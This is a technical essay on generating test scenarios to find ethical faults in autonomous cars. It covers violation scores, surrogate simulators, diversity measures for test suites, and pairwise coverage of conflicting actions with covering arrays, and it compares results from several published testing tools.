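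Suppose a law requires the car's speed to always stay below 80 km/h. To break it, the car must at some point go faster than 80. If its top speed in a run is 85, the statement "at some point faster than 80" has a robustness of 5, and the run breaks the law. If its top speed is 78, the robustness is −2, so the run is legal but closer to a violation than one with a top speed of 50. For two conditions joined by "and", the robustness is the smaller of their two robustness values, and for "or" it is the larger.

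A car can break a law in several ways. At a yellow light, a car that has reached the stop line should go, and one that is still a safe distance away should stop, so a car can break the rule by hesitating or by rushing. *LawBreaker* derives these ways automatically from each law's formula, and it derived 82 in total from the testable laws. For each way it has not yet achieved, it keeps the scenario that has come closest so far, and it breeds new scenarios from those.

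Sun and colleagues tested two versions of Baidu's Apollo and found violations of 14 laws. In 173 of the generated tests, the car also had an accident. The researchers gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects because its perception module was still under development. Someone testing for ethical faults might do this on purpose, to rule out the possibility that the car hit a pedestrian because it failed to detect her.

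The search had a modest advantage over random generation. With 420 tests for each method and four repetitions, it covered on average between 0.75 and 4.75 more of the 82 ways to commit a violation, depending on the road layout and the version of Apollo. The largest difference was 23.5 against 18.75. Random tests do fairly well here because many traffic violations are common. Search should have a larger advantage in finding ethical conflicts that need several conditions at once, but this experiment cannot confirm that.

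The law closest to the ambulance example requires a car at a junction without traffic lights to stop until no vehicle with priority is ahead. The tool counts ambulances as priority vehicles. Neither version of Apollo broke this law in the tests. Apollo may obey it reliably, but the formula may also have given the search little help, because "a priority vehicle is ahead" is either true or false, with no measure of how close an ambulance is to making it true.

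Three tools from 2026 also build scenarios from laws or logical formulas:

- *ROMAN* (2026) replaces mutation with a neural network that learns how traffic events fit together and composes whole scenarios from them. It produced violations of all 81 clauses in its evaluation, while *LawBreaker* missed 8 of them at intersections of two-way roads. High-risk violations made up 18.25% of its results there, against 1.75% for *LawBreaker*.
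- *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) uses a language model to turn laws into constraints on scenarios, then applies an evolutionary search. It triggered all ten types of violation it was tried on, one more than the best earlier tool.
- *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) has a language model draft formulas that describe dangerous driving scenarios. Robustness varies smoothly almost everywhere, so the method can calculate which way to change a scenario instead of trying random mutations. The sign of the same number gives the verdict, just as the sign of *V* does.

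None of these tools looks for ethical faults. Robustness measures how far a run is from obeying a rule, whereas the violation score measures how far a choice is from the best one available. If a car crosses a red light to clear the way for an ambulance, a legal test records a violation, even though the car did the right thing under a model that ranks making way for ambulances above obeying traffic lights. A tester could still use the robustness formulas in an ethical test, by grading how well each choice meets each duty and then subtracting the grade of the car's choice from that of the best alternative.

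### Finding the better action

That alternative is the expensive part. Written out in full, the task is

$$\max_{s}\ \Big[\max_{a'}\ Obj(a', s) - Obj(a_s, s)\Big] - \varepsilon$$

where $a_s$ is what the car does in scenario *s* and *a′* runs over everything it could have done instead. There is one search inside another. If the tester tries 50 alternatives in each of 420 scenarios, that makes 21,000 extra simulations, or about two weeks of computing at one minute each.

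Since both searches look for a maximum, the tester can merge them. Each candidate is a scenario paired with one alternative action, and the algorithm mutates both. A candidate needs only two simulations, one with the car driving itself and one with a script carrying out the alternative. The ideal action is at least as good as the alternative, so the score may be too low but never too high. An incomplete search for alternatives will therefore miss some faults, but it won't report false ones as long as the simulator is accurate for both runs.

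The other way to save time is to use a surrogate model, and AmbieGen is good evidence that this can work. Its search for difficult roads replaced the driving simulator with a few equations for how a car moves and steers, and could evaluate 100,000 roads in about 25 minutes. The full simulator can take several minutes per scenario. At three minutes each, 100,000 roads would take about 208 days.

The equations were not very accurate, even after tuning. At the point where the predicted and simulated paths were furthest apart, the gap averaged 13.74 (apparently in metres, on a map 200 metres wide). The search still outperformed random search. Humeniuk and colleagues gave each method two hours and ran the resulting roads in the full simulator, where AmbieGen caused 14 failures on average and random search caused 8. AmbieGen also found far more failures than a search that used the full simulator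 for every candidate, with nearly every AmbieGen run beating every run of that search. A surrogate only has to rank roads roughly, because the full simulator then checks whether they cause failures.

Frenetic, the best tool in a 2021 competition for such generators, caused 14 failures, the same number as AmbieGen. RIGAA, a later generator by Humeniuk and colleagues, came second in the *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023).

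For the robot, the surrogate was a route planner, and the search was for rooms that made the planner's route as long as possible. In one example, the route was about 79 metres in a random room and about 202 metres in an evolved one. Long routes are harder to follow because they have many turns. The evolved rooms caused 9 failures in two hours, compared with 2 for random rooms.

These surrogates predict where an agent will struggle. An ethical test also needs a surrogate that predicts what a better agent would have done, and this one has to be more accurate. Ranking roads imprecisely wastes a few simulations at worst, but overestimating how well a better agent would have done makes the test report faults that don't exist.

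### Findings that are not faults

A search for high-scoring scenarios will also find mistakes in the scoring. If a scenario scores high for the wrong reason, selection keeps it and crossover passes its features on to new scenarios. Random sampling is subject to the same scoring mistakes, but it doesn't use the scores to generate new scenarios.

Crossover can produce impossible scenarios, such as two cars in the same place or a road that intersects itself. Sun and colleagues prevent this by keeping every mutation within valid limits and never exchanging vehicle or pedestrian positions between scenarios. AmbieGen allows invalid roads but gives them a score of 0. In the two-hour comparison, about 8% of AmbieGen's final roads were invalid, compared with 28% of Frenetic's.

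In the ambulance search, the penalty score for an impossible street has to be lower than any score a valid scenario can get. AmbieGen's valid roads score above 0, but a harmless ambulance scenario scores −0.4, so an impossible street with a score of 0 would rank above almost every valid one.

A valid scenario can still be absurd. *LawBreaker* can place an obstacle anywhere, and Sun and colleagues give the example of a meteorite on a crosswalk. This may be acceptable in a crash test, since the car should avoid the obstacle whatever it is. But a stakeholder judging the car's ethics will probably learn little from a street that could not exist, so the tester may want to limit the search to combinations that occur in real traffic.

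The violation score should exclude scenarios like C, in which every option was bad, but it fails to do so when the estimate of the ideal is wrong. For example, if a surrogate wrongly predicts that the car could have fit into a 4-metre space, C appears to have a harmless option with no delay, and its score rises from −0.4 to 0.4. To catch such errors, the tester should save the alternative action with every reported fault and run it in the full simulator, in the same scenario. If the alternative does no better than the car's own choice, the tester discards the finding. Otherwise, the developers get the failure along with a demonstration of what the car should have done.

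Hindsight is harder to exclude. AmbieGen's route planner has a full map of the walls, while the robot has to discover them as it goes. On the ambulance street, a planner with access to the cyclist's future movements might recommend swinging into the cyclist's path because the cyclist is about to turn off. The car would not have this information, so taking that risk would itself be an ethical fault. The King's formula avoids this problem in principle because it defines the ideal *after α*, meaning for an agent that has received the same percepts. In practice, the tester can run both actions against several continuations that fit what the car had perceived (the cyclist turns off, rides on, or falls) and compare the average values.

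The same scenario can end differently on a second run, for example because messages between the simulator and the car arrive late. If 5% of harmless scenarios failed by accident, a search with 420 tests would report about 21 false faults. Sun and colleagues reran each test that revealed an issue at least three times to confirm that they could reproduce it. At the same 5% rate, three accidental failures in a row would happen about once in 8,000 cases, so almost no false faults would remain.

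This rule is too strict for real but intermittent faults. A car that blocks the ambulance in half of all runs has a serious defect, yet it would fail three reruns in a row only 12.5% of the time. It is better to run both the car's choice and the alternative, say, 20 times each and report how often and by how much the car falls short. This would take too many runs to do for every candidate, but it is practical for the few the search returns at the end.

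Repeating a test cannot catch an error that the simulator makes every time. Sun and colleagues accept that any given problem may come from the simulator rather than the car.

### What a search cannot prove

If a search finds no fault, the car may have none, or the search may have missed the scenarios that would expose one. After 3,000 random tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 scenarios of that kind. But the scenarios in a genetic search are not a random sample, because each generation depends on the last, so the number of failures, even if it is zero, can't be used to estimate how often the car would fail in traffic.

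*Model checking* can prove that a fault is absent. It starts from a formal model that describes every state the agent and its surroundings can be in and every step from one state to the next. A program then checks all the states the agent can reach and either confirms that the required property holds in every one or returns a sequence of steps that breaks it. For the car, the property might be that it never chooses to block an ambulance while a harmless way past is open. Akintunde and colleagues cite Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), who applied a model checker called AJPF to a robot's *consequence engine*, the component that predicts the outcome of each possible action.

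The proof covers only the model. If the model has no cyclists, or assumes that the car always knows how much room there is at the kerb, a car that passes verification may still block an ambulance on a real street because it misjudged the space. Leaving things out is hard to avoid because the number of states grows very quickly. With only 100 possible values for each of the four numbers in the ambulance example, there are 100 million starting situations. Humeniuk and colleagues say that exhaustive exploration in general becomes infeasible as models get more complex.

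Unlike model checking, search can run the car's actual software, with all its delays and steering errors, and needs no access to the code. But it covers only a few hundred or a few thousand runs. The two methods can be combined if the agent has a separate component for ethical choices that is small enough to model. A model checker can prove that this component always picks the best option available to it, and a search can look for streets where the rest of the car gives it the wrong options. A car driven by one large neural network has no such component to check, so the tester can only use search.

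## How the difference between scenarios is measured

A search that only maximises violations tends to return many copies of one fault. In the ambulance example, the highest-scoring scenario was one where the car waits for a cyclist although it had time to pull in first. That scenario becomes a parent in the next generation, and its children differ from it by a few metres or half a second, so most of them trigger the same fault. They replace scenarios that scored slightly lower but might have led to a different fault. After several generations, nearly every scenario descends from that one parent.

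If a search returns twenty near-identical tests involving the same cyclist, developers learn about the defect from the first and very little from the other nineteen. Stakeholders who have time to review only twenty tests see no other situation. *DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about safety testing: a tool that only counts failures can use up its test budget on near-identical scenarios.

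To keep the test suite diverse, Akintunde and colleagues suggest aiming for uniformity and checking it with a statistical test such as the L2 test. They don't specify what should be uniform. Conflicts between duties are a natural choice, because they want test cases that put ethical principles into conflict.

### Counting the pairs that match

Conflicts between the car's three duties fall into four classes, one for each pair of duties and one for scenarios in which all three conflict. Two searches could each return ten scenarios, with one suite balanced across these classes and the other concentrated in only some of them.

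| Conflict | Lopsided suite | Balanced suite |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance against cars | 7 | 3 |
| Ambulance against people | 1 | 3 |
| People against cars | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 2 |
| Matching pairs, out of 45 | 21 | 8 |

To apply the L2 test, the tester goes through every possible pair of scenarios and counts the pairs in which both belong to the same class. Ten scenarios form 45 pairs. A class of seven contains 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs and a class of one contains none, so the lopsided suite has 21 matches. The balanced suite has 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8. For *n* scenarios, of which *n*ₖ fall in class *k*, the share of matching pairs is

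$$C = \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)/2}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The test comes from *On Testing Expansion in Bounded-Degree Graphs* (Goldreich and Ron, 2000), which gives an algorithm for checking whether a large network is well connected without looking at all of it. The algorithm starts many random walks from the same point and counts how often two walks end in the same place. In a well-connected network, a long enough walk is almost equally likely to end anywhere, so few pairs match.

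The same reasoning works for scenarios that a program draws at random. If each draw lands in class *k* with probability *p*ₖ, two independent draws both land in class *k* with probability *p*ₖ², so they match with probability Σ*p*ₖ². With *K* classes, a little algebra gives

$$\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{1}{K} = \sum_k \left(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

The right-hand side is the squared straight-line (L2) distance between the actual probabilities and equal ones. It is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when every class has probability 1/*K*. With four classes, the chance of a match is therefore at least one quarter. A generator that produced the four conflicts with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would have a 52% chance of a match.

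With only four classes, a tester could look at the counts directly, but the pair count gives the search a single number to lower. A new scenario creates one match for every scenario already in its class. An eleventh scenario would therefore add seven matches to the lopsided suite if it set the ambulance against cars again, but only one if it posed any other conflict. Subtracting a weighted count of these matches from the violation score would favor scenarios away from the cyclist's street.

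### When a suite is more even than chance

The balanced suite has 8 matches in 45 pairs, or about 18%. This is below 25%, the lowest possible average for random draws, because that average covers many random suites, which are rarely evenly balanced. Ten draws from four equally likely classes produce 11.25 matches on average, and only about one such suite in seven has as few as 8.

A tester who deliberately balances the suite removes this unevenness. A scenario in a class of three matches two of the other nine scenarios (22%), and a scenario in a class of two matches one (11%), so the average over all ten is 18%. The effect is smaller in larger suites, since 100 scenarios in four equal classes have a match rate of 24.2%. For a suite of ten, the right comparison is therefore the lowest possible count of 8 matching pairs, not the random-draw value.

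The full statistical test asks for something stronger, which is evidence about the generator that produced the suite. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016), in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, proved that comparing the number of matches with a fixed threshold gives the right answer at least three times in four, provided the sample has at least

$$\frac{3200\sqrt{K}}{\epsilon^2}$$

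scenarios. Here ε is not the oracle's tolerance but the unevenness the test should detect, measured by adding up how far each class is from an equal share. If one conflict took half of all scenarios and the other three split the rest equally, ε would be 0.5, and the formula would ask for 25,600 scenarios. That is a guarantee for the worst case, with a generous constant, and a strong imbalance shows up much sooner. Ten fair draws would give 21 or more matches only about 1.6% of the time.

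The required sample grows with the square root of the number of classes, so going from four classes to 10,000 multiplies it by only 50. The test can therefore detect unevenness even when most classes are still empty.

These probabilities don't apply directly to a genetic search, because its scenarios are not independent draws. The count still describes the suite accurately, but it can't support a claim about what the search would return next time.

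Instead of aiming for equal shares for each conflict class, *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) trains a generator to sample uniformly from all the tests that a system fails. If 90% of the failing streets involved the ambulance and a parked car, about 90% of the samples would show that conflict. This would suit a tester who wants a representative sample of the failures in the chosen space of scenarios. Equal shares are better for finding rare faults, though they can waste runs on a class in which the car has no faults.

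### Different streets, same conflict

A suite can vary in its inputs, in what the agent does, or in the ethical conflicts it poses. It often varies in one of these ways but not in another, as three scenarios illustrate. In all three, the car blocks the ambulance, and the verdicts assume a tolerance of 0.4.

| Scenario | Ambulance | Conditions | Only way to make room | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
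| Noon street | 60 m behind, 50 km/h | dry, daylight | scrape a parked car | fail |
| Night street | 160 m behind, 74 km/h | rain, darkness | scrape a parked car | fail |
| Noon street with pedestrian | 60 m behind, 50 km/h | dry, daylight | hit a pedestrian | pass |

The noon street and the night street look very different, but they pose the same conflict and reveal the same fault. Replacing the parked car with a pedestrian changes only one input but reverses the verdict. A measure of behaviour would show no difference between the three scenarios, because the car does the same thing in each.

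Input diversity is the easiest to measure, since the tester can compare two scenarios without running either. Measuring behavioural diversity requires simulating each scenario, but it can reveal differences that are not apparent from the inputs, such as a car that brakes on one street and swerves on an almost identical one. Measuring conflict diversity requires the ethical model and some knowledge of the alternative actions. For example, to classify the noon street correctly, the tester has to know that scraping the parked car was the only way to make room. Much of this information is already available if the search simulates alternative actions to compute the violation score.

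Some violations involve no conflict. The car that waited for the cyclist had a harmless option, so its scenario belongs in none of the four classes. The tester could sort such scenarios by the duty the car broke.

The count is also less informative when the classes are too broad or too narrow. Classes that are too broad would group a car that misjudges gaps with one that gives too much weight to protecting its paintwork, although their developers would have to fix different things. If every scenario has its own class, no two scenarios ever match, so even twenty copies of the cyclist's street would be measured as completely diverse.

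### Measuring distance instead of counting classes

A distance-based measure avoids classes. It treats each scenario as a point whose coordinates are the adjustable numbers, and averages the straight-line distance over all pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert$$

Chu and colleagues use this average as one of their measures. (Their printed formula leaves out the factor *n* − 1, but they describe it as a mean.)

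The tester must first put metres, speeds and weather on a common scale, for instance by making each entry run from 0 to 1. Suppose the noon and night streets then differ by 0.5 in the ambulance's distance, 0.4 in its speed, 1 in rain and 1 in darkness. The distance between the two scenarios is √(0.25 + 0.16 + 1 + 1), or about 1.55. The noon street and its version with a pedestrian differ by 1 in a single entry, so their distance is 1. A search that already has the noon street and selects for variety would therefore choose the night street over the version with a pedestrian, even though only the pedestrian changes the conflict.

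The tester could give the pedestrian entry more weight, but the distance measure would then include an ethical judgment too. With conflict classes, that judgment is at least explicit.

Duplicates can also raise the average distance between scenarios. Ten scenarios spaced evenly along a single scale from 0 to 1 have an average distance of 0.41. With five identical scenarios at each end instead, the average rises to 0.56, although the suite contains only two different scenarios. In *Test Set Diameter*, Feldt, Poulding and colleagues (2015) object to measures that only compare tests pair by pair, and propose one from information theory that covers the whole set at once.

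*A Survey of the Metrics, Uses, and Subjects of Diversity-Based Techniques* (2023) uses the term "diversity-based" only for techniques that measure similarity. It excludes those that divide the input space into classes, sometimes with a human expert's help. Someone testing for ethical faults has good reason to use both, because classes can spread the test suite over different ethical conflicts, and a similarity measure can then keep the scenarios within a class from duplicating each other.

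### What diversity added in experiments

Researchers have used three tools to test whether variety helps to find faults. OutGen searched for ordinary program bugs, while INDAGO-Nexus and DiCriTest searched for safety and task failures. The tools measured the diversity of inputs, outputs or behaviour. None of them searched for ethical faults or measured the diversity of ethical conflicts.

OutGen is the oldest and the closest to the King's idea of uniformity. It turns a program into a logical formula and uses hashing to choose inputs whose outputs spread evenly over the possible values (Menéndez, Boreale and colleagues, 2020, *Output sampling for output diversity in automatic unit test generation*). Menéndez later co-wrote the King's proposal, which may be why uniformity appears there too.

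The method's test sets reached an average *mutation score* of up to 92%, meaning they detected up to 92% of the small defects that researchers put into the programs on purpose. On real defects, 70% of the test sets found the bug. Menéndez and colleagues also report improvements over other methods of up to 4,150% in mutation score and 963% in bug detection. A mutation score cannot exceed 100%, so the 4,150% gain must be over a method that scored below 2.4%. The method needs the program's code, which a tester doesn't have when the car is a black box.

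*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) presents INDAGO-Nexus, a tool for testing agents that learned by trial and error. It needs only a simulator and the agent's training logs. It builds on an earlier tool, INDAGO, that searched only for failures. Both tools train a small neural network on the training logs to predict how likely a scenario is to make the agent fail. INDAGO-Nexus adds a second goal, the scenario's distance from the ones it has already kept. Whenever the search stops improving, the tool keeps one scenario that is a good compromise between the two goals and continues searching. At the end, it runs the kept scenarios on the real agent.

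The researchers ran each tool 50 times on three agents: one that parks a car, one that drives a car along a track, and one that makes a simulated humanoid walk. To count distinct failures, they grouped the failing runs by the path the agent took (or, for the humanoid, its vertical movement). These are the median results:

| Agent | Failures, Nexus / INDAGO | Distinct failures, Nexus / INDAGO | Evenness of inputs, Nexus / INDAGO |
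|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 10 / 14.5 | 7 / 5 | 63.95 / 0.00 |
| Driving | not compared here | 5.5 / 3 | 57.06 / 61.72 |
| Humanoid | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0.00 / 28.90 |

The parking results show the copying problem most clearly. INDAGO found more failures but fewer kinds of failure, and its evenness score of 0 means that in a typical run all its failing scenarios fell into one group of similar inputs. Adding diversity reduced the number of failures by about a third but increased the number of distinct failures by two.

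The driving result is weaker than the reported gain of 83% suggests. The number of distinct failures varied widely between runs, with a median of 5.5 and an interquartile range of 6. The agent's paths were more diverse than INDAGO's, but the inputs were not. Bartlett and colleagues also tried keeping the scenario with the highest predicted chance of failure instead of the compromise. This cut the distinct failures from 7 to 4 for parking but raised them slightly to 6 for driving. Diversity didn't help on the humanoid.

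INDAGO-Nexus also found its first failure 18% to 67% sooner than INDAGO, depending on the agent. But INDAGO's times barely changed from run to run, which suggests that it worked to a fixed time limit while INDAGO-Nexus could stop early. If so, the speed-up may have little to do with diversity.

DiCriTest measures variety in both inputs and behaviour. It divides the space of possible scenarios into boxes and counts the tests and failures in each. It keeps making small changes to known scenarios as long as these changes keep producing failures. When the failure rate drops, it moves to untried boxes, often next to boxes where the agent failed before. It also estimates how unusual each run's trajectory is compared with those of earlier runs, and keeps scenarios that produce unusual trajectories.

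Chu and colleagues compared it with MDPFuzz, an earlier general testing tool, on five agents. A scenario is "critical" if the agent fails its task or uses up its permitted attempts.

| Agent | Gain in critical scenarios | Boxes reached, DiCriTest / MDPFuzz | Average distance | Similarity of trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 22% | 135 / 98 | 11% lower | 26% lower |
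| Group navigation | 31% | 645 / 473 | 2% higher | 99% lower |
| Two-legged walker | 20% | 151 / 123 | not measured | 32% higher |
| Car trained by trial and error | 183% | 42 / 9 | 35% higher | about 4,000 times higher |
| Car trained by imitation | 25% | 67 / 14 | 13% higher | 97% lower |

The paper reports an average gain of 56% in critical scenarios, but the average falls to 24% without the car trained by trial and error. The trajectory figures here are based on the paper's results table, and its text gives different percentages for some of them.

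DiCriTest reached more boxes for every agent, but this didn't always mean more varied behaviour. For the car trained by trial and error, DiCriTest's inputs were much more spread out than MDPFuzz's, but the resulting trajectories were far more alike. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the tool finding similar failures in different parts of the input space, as with the noon street and the night street.

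Random sampling also did surprisingly well on diversity. On the aircraft system, DiCriTest found 973 critical scenarios in 135 boxes. The reported gain of 172% over random sampling implies that random sampling found only about 360, but these were spread across 303 boxes. Random sampling would therefore have been better for finding distinct faults if failures in different boxes usually had different causes, but the experiment didn't check whether they did.

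## How combinations of competing actions are covered

A test suite can be diverse and still never make an autonomous car choose between blocking an ambulance and hitting a pedestrian. A tester can find such gaps by listing the choices the suite should include and counting how many it does. Akintunde and colleagues suggest measuring "t-wise coverage of possible choices among actions", where *t* is the number of competing actions in each choice.

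They give no formula, but the obvious one is

$$Cov_t(T) = \frac{|P_t(T)|}{|F_t|}$$

Here $F_t$ contains every set of *t* actions that some possible scenario could offer together, and $P_t(T)$ contains the sets that the suite *T* offers. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether a set of simulated drives is adequate, uses the same kind of fraction for categories such as risk and behaviour, and also excludes inadmissible categories from the total.

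### Counting choices in a small suite

Suppose the car has six possible responses to the ambulance: wait in front of it, pull into a free space, scrape a parked car, mount the kerb, cross a red light, or hit a pedestrian. Six actions form 15 pairs and 20 triples. If the simulated streets have no parking near traffic lights, a red light cannot appear in the same scenario as a free space or a parked car. That removes two pairs and the seven triples that contain either pair, leaving 13 pairs and 13 triples.

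| Scenario | Actions open to the car | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full street | wait, scrape | 1 |
| Street with a gap | wait, free space, kerb | 3 |
| Traffic light | wait, red light, pedestrian | 3 |
| Narrow street | wait, scrape, pedestrian | 1 |

This suite covers 8 of the 13 pairs (62%) and 3 of the 13 triples (23%). If the tester had counted the two impossible pairs, no suite could cover more than 87% of pairs.

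In a real simulator, it is harder to tell which pairs are impossible. A pair that the search has never produced may only be rare. Similarly, randomly chosen routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts well, according to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. A tester who excludes every pair that is hard to produce will get a high coverage score by ignoring the rare conflicts.

The plain count can also reach 100% with just two crowded scenarios. One offers everything except the red light and covers ten pairs, and the other offers waiting, the kerb, the red light and the pedestrian and adds the remaining three. But in the first scenario the car can pull into the free space without harming anyone, and any sensible car will do so, so the run doesn't show whether it would choose to scrape a parked car or hit a pedestrian.

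The tester can close the loophole by counting a pair only if it includes the best action available in the scenario. Suppose the ethical model rates mounting the kerb and crossing a red light as unequally bad, but both as less bad than blocking the ambulance. The crowded scenarios then pose 7 pairs instead of 13, and the suite in the table poses 6 instead of 8. One of the pairs the suite loses is waiting versus hitting a pedestrian, because the car had a better option than either in both scenarios with a pedestrian. The suite therefore never tests whether the car would run someone over to let the ambulance past.

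The stricter count gives a narrow guarantee. If the car always ranks the six actions in the same order, a suite that covers all 13 pairs will expose any pair the car ranks in the wrong order, as long as the difference in value exceeds the oracle's tolerance. The suite could still miss faults in a car whose preference between two actions changes when a third is available, which is the reason to cover triples as well.

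### Choices offered, choices made and actions in sequence

"Covering" a pair of actions could mean that a scenario offered the car both, that the car took one over the other, or that it took one and later the other. The King's paper supports the first reading, since it refers to "possible choices" and, for the ambulance, calls for "all possible pairwise choices among conflicting actions". This reading also suits test generation, because a generator can control which actions it offers but not which one a black-box agent picks.

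If the tester required the car to choose each action over the other, the 13 pairs would give 26 outcomes to cover. A car that followed a fixed, correct ranking could produce only 13 of them. It would score 50%, and only a car with faults could score higher. That makes the measure useless as a target, but the car's choices are still worth recording. A good car might scrape a bumper to save the ambulance a minute but refuse to wreck three cars to save it a second. A car that makes the same choice in both cases may be ignoring how serious the consequences are.

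Counting actions in sequence would detect faults that depend on order, such as a car that mounts the kerb to let an ambulance past and then swings back in front of a second one. Six actions form 30 ordered pairs before the tester removes impossible ones. The tester would have to apply the deontological oracle after every step to catch faults that depend on order.

*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) uses a confusingly similar term, "agent action coverage", for the behaviour of simulated pedestrians who step into the road to test a car. This measure does not include whether the car passed the test.

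### How six tests cover 180 pairs of values

The t-wise idea comes from *combinatorial testing*, which software engineers use when a program has too many settings to try every combination. A 2019 tutorial by NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of ten effects that can each be on or off, which makes 1,024 combinations. If a fault needs only two particular settings to occur together, the tester only has to include each pair of settings in some test. Ten effects form 45 pairs, each with four combinations of on and off, so the tests must cover 180 pairs of settings.

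A *covering array* is a table of tests that contains all of them. For ten yes-or-no parameters, six tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
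| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every parameter is off in test 1, so every pair is off together at least once. Each parameter is on in exactly three of the other five tests. Any two sets of three tests out of five must overlap, so every pair is also on together in at least one test. No two parameters are on in the same three tests, so each parameter in a pair is on in some test where the other is off.

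*N* tests can cover the pairs of at most

$$k = \binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}$$

yes-or-no parameters, which gives 10 for six tests and 126 for ten. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* credits this result to Kleitman and Spencer and, independently, to Katona. Parameters with more values need larger arrays. For driving scenarios, *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* describes a common arrangement in which the array assigns each parameter an interval, such as a range of speeds, and random sampling then picks a number from it.

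### Why covered streets can miss the conflict

A test suite can cover every pair of street conditions without the car ever facing a moral choice. The conflict between the ambulance, a parked car and a pedestrian needs four conditions at once. Let column A stand for an ambulance behind, F for no room ahead, G for a parked car on one side and J for a pedestrian on the other. The suite in the table has 100% pair coverage, but A and F are both on only in test 2, where G is off, so the car never faces the conflict.

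Most other choices of columns would miss the conflict too. Only 75 of the 210 ways to pick four columns have all four on in the same test, so a tester who assigned the conditions to columns at random would have a 36% chance of including the conflict. Six tests with every value picked by coin flip would have a 32% chance.

An array that covers every set of four conditions would include these four together, but the resulting test may still not force the car to choose between two actions. The pedestrian may be 50 metres away, or may arrive after the car has pulled over. The array also includes tests of combinations, such as rain and darkness, that may have no bearing on any duty. The tester can instead aim to cover the 13 pairs of actions. This is more work, because no parameter can be set to "the car must scrape or wait", so the search has to find streets where that is true.

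Each pair of actions covers mild and serious cases. If the tester splits each action's consequences into three levels of severity, each pair becomes nine combinations, and the 13 pairs become 117. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends testing the boundaries of each range as well as t-wise coverage of the influential factors. In an ethical test, the boundary to look for is the delay at which scraping the car becomes better than waiting.

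### Search against covering arrays on an emergency brake

Researchers have compared covering arrays with search in safety testing, though apparently not on ethical choices. In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) tested two industrial prototypes of an automatic emergency brake. All methods used the same list of parameters, describing up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. An array covering all pairs of parameter values needed 978 tests, so they gave random testing the same number and a genetic algorithm roughly as many. They repeated the random and search-based methods ten times each. They also ran an array covering all triples, which needed 21,418 tests.

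The researchers sorted crashes into five types: one for hitting the vehicle in front, and four for hitting either of the two pedestrians with the front or the side of the car. The table gives averages for search and random testing.

| Method | Tests | Failures, brake 1 / brake 2 | Crash types found, brake 1 / brake 2 | Pairs of values covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | about 900 to 1,020 | 198 / 397 | 3.3 / 3.4 | 75% |
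| Random | 978 | 39 / 34 | 2.8 / 3.1 | 80% |
| Array for pairs | 978 | 36 / 77 | 4 / 5 | 100% |
| Array for triples | 21,418 | 1,851 / 1,898 | 5 / 5 | 100% |

Search found far more failures than the pairwise covering array, but fewer types of failure. Its fitness function rewarded only scenarios that came close to a crash, so the search kept returning to the crashes that were easiest to cause and covered fewer pairs than random testing.

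The array's advantage depends on a small number of crashes. On the second brake, the array for pairs found the rarest crash type, a frontal collision with the second pedestrian, in only one of its 978 tests. On the first brake, the same array missed collisions with the vehicle in front. The array for triples found two of these, but it had 22 times as many tests. The ten random suites for the first brake, with 9,780 tests in total, together also found all five crash types.

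The evidence for arrays is better on the second brake. The array for triples produced 286 frontal collisions with the second pedestrian. At the same rate, the ten random suites would have produced about 130, but they produced none. The difference is too large to be chance, so the random generator probably almost never built scenes in which this crash happens.

Klück and colleagues call it an open question how many parameters need to be combined when testing automated driving. In the studies of servers and databases that they cite, combinations of four to six parameters were enough to reveal all faults.

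### Seeded faults as a yardstick

Researchers can measure how many defects a method misses by deliberately adding defects to the agent, called *seeded faults*, and checking how many the tests reveal. A count of crash types doesn't show this.

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, covered combinations of three distances in tests of a simple car that had to find a target in a road network. The distances were from the start to the target, from the last junction to the target, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. Each distance had six levels, giving 216 kinds of situation. A coverage-guided generator produced 20,000 random maps and ran only those with a kind of situation it had not yet covered. For comparison, a random generator ran every map it produced until it had used the same computing time.

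The coverage-guided method filled about 170 of the 216 slots, compared with 78 for the random method. But its maps revealed an average of 5.05 of the seven seeded faults, against 4.50 for the random method's maps, a difference Hawkins and Alexander did not consider practically significant. Both methods found all seven faults overall. In further runs with coverage between 38% and 68%, coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often the tests found a fault.

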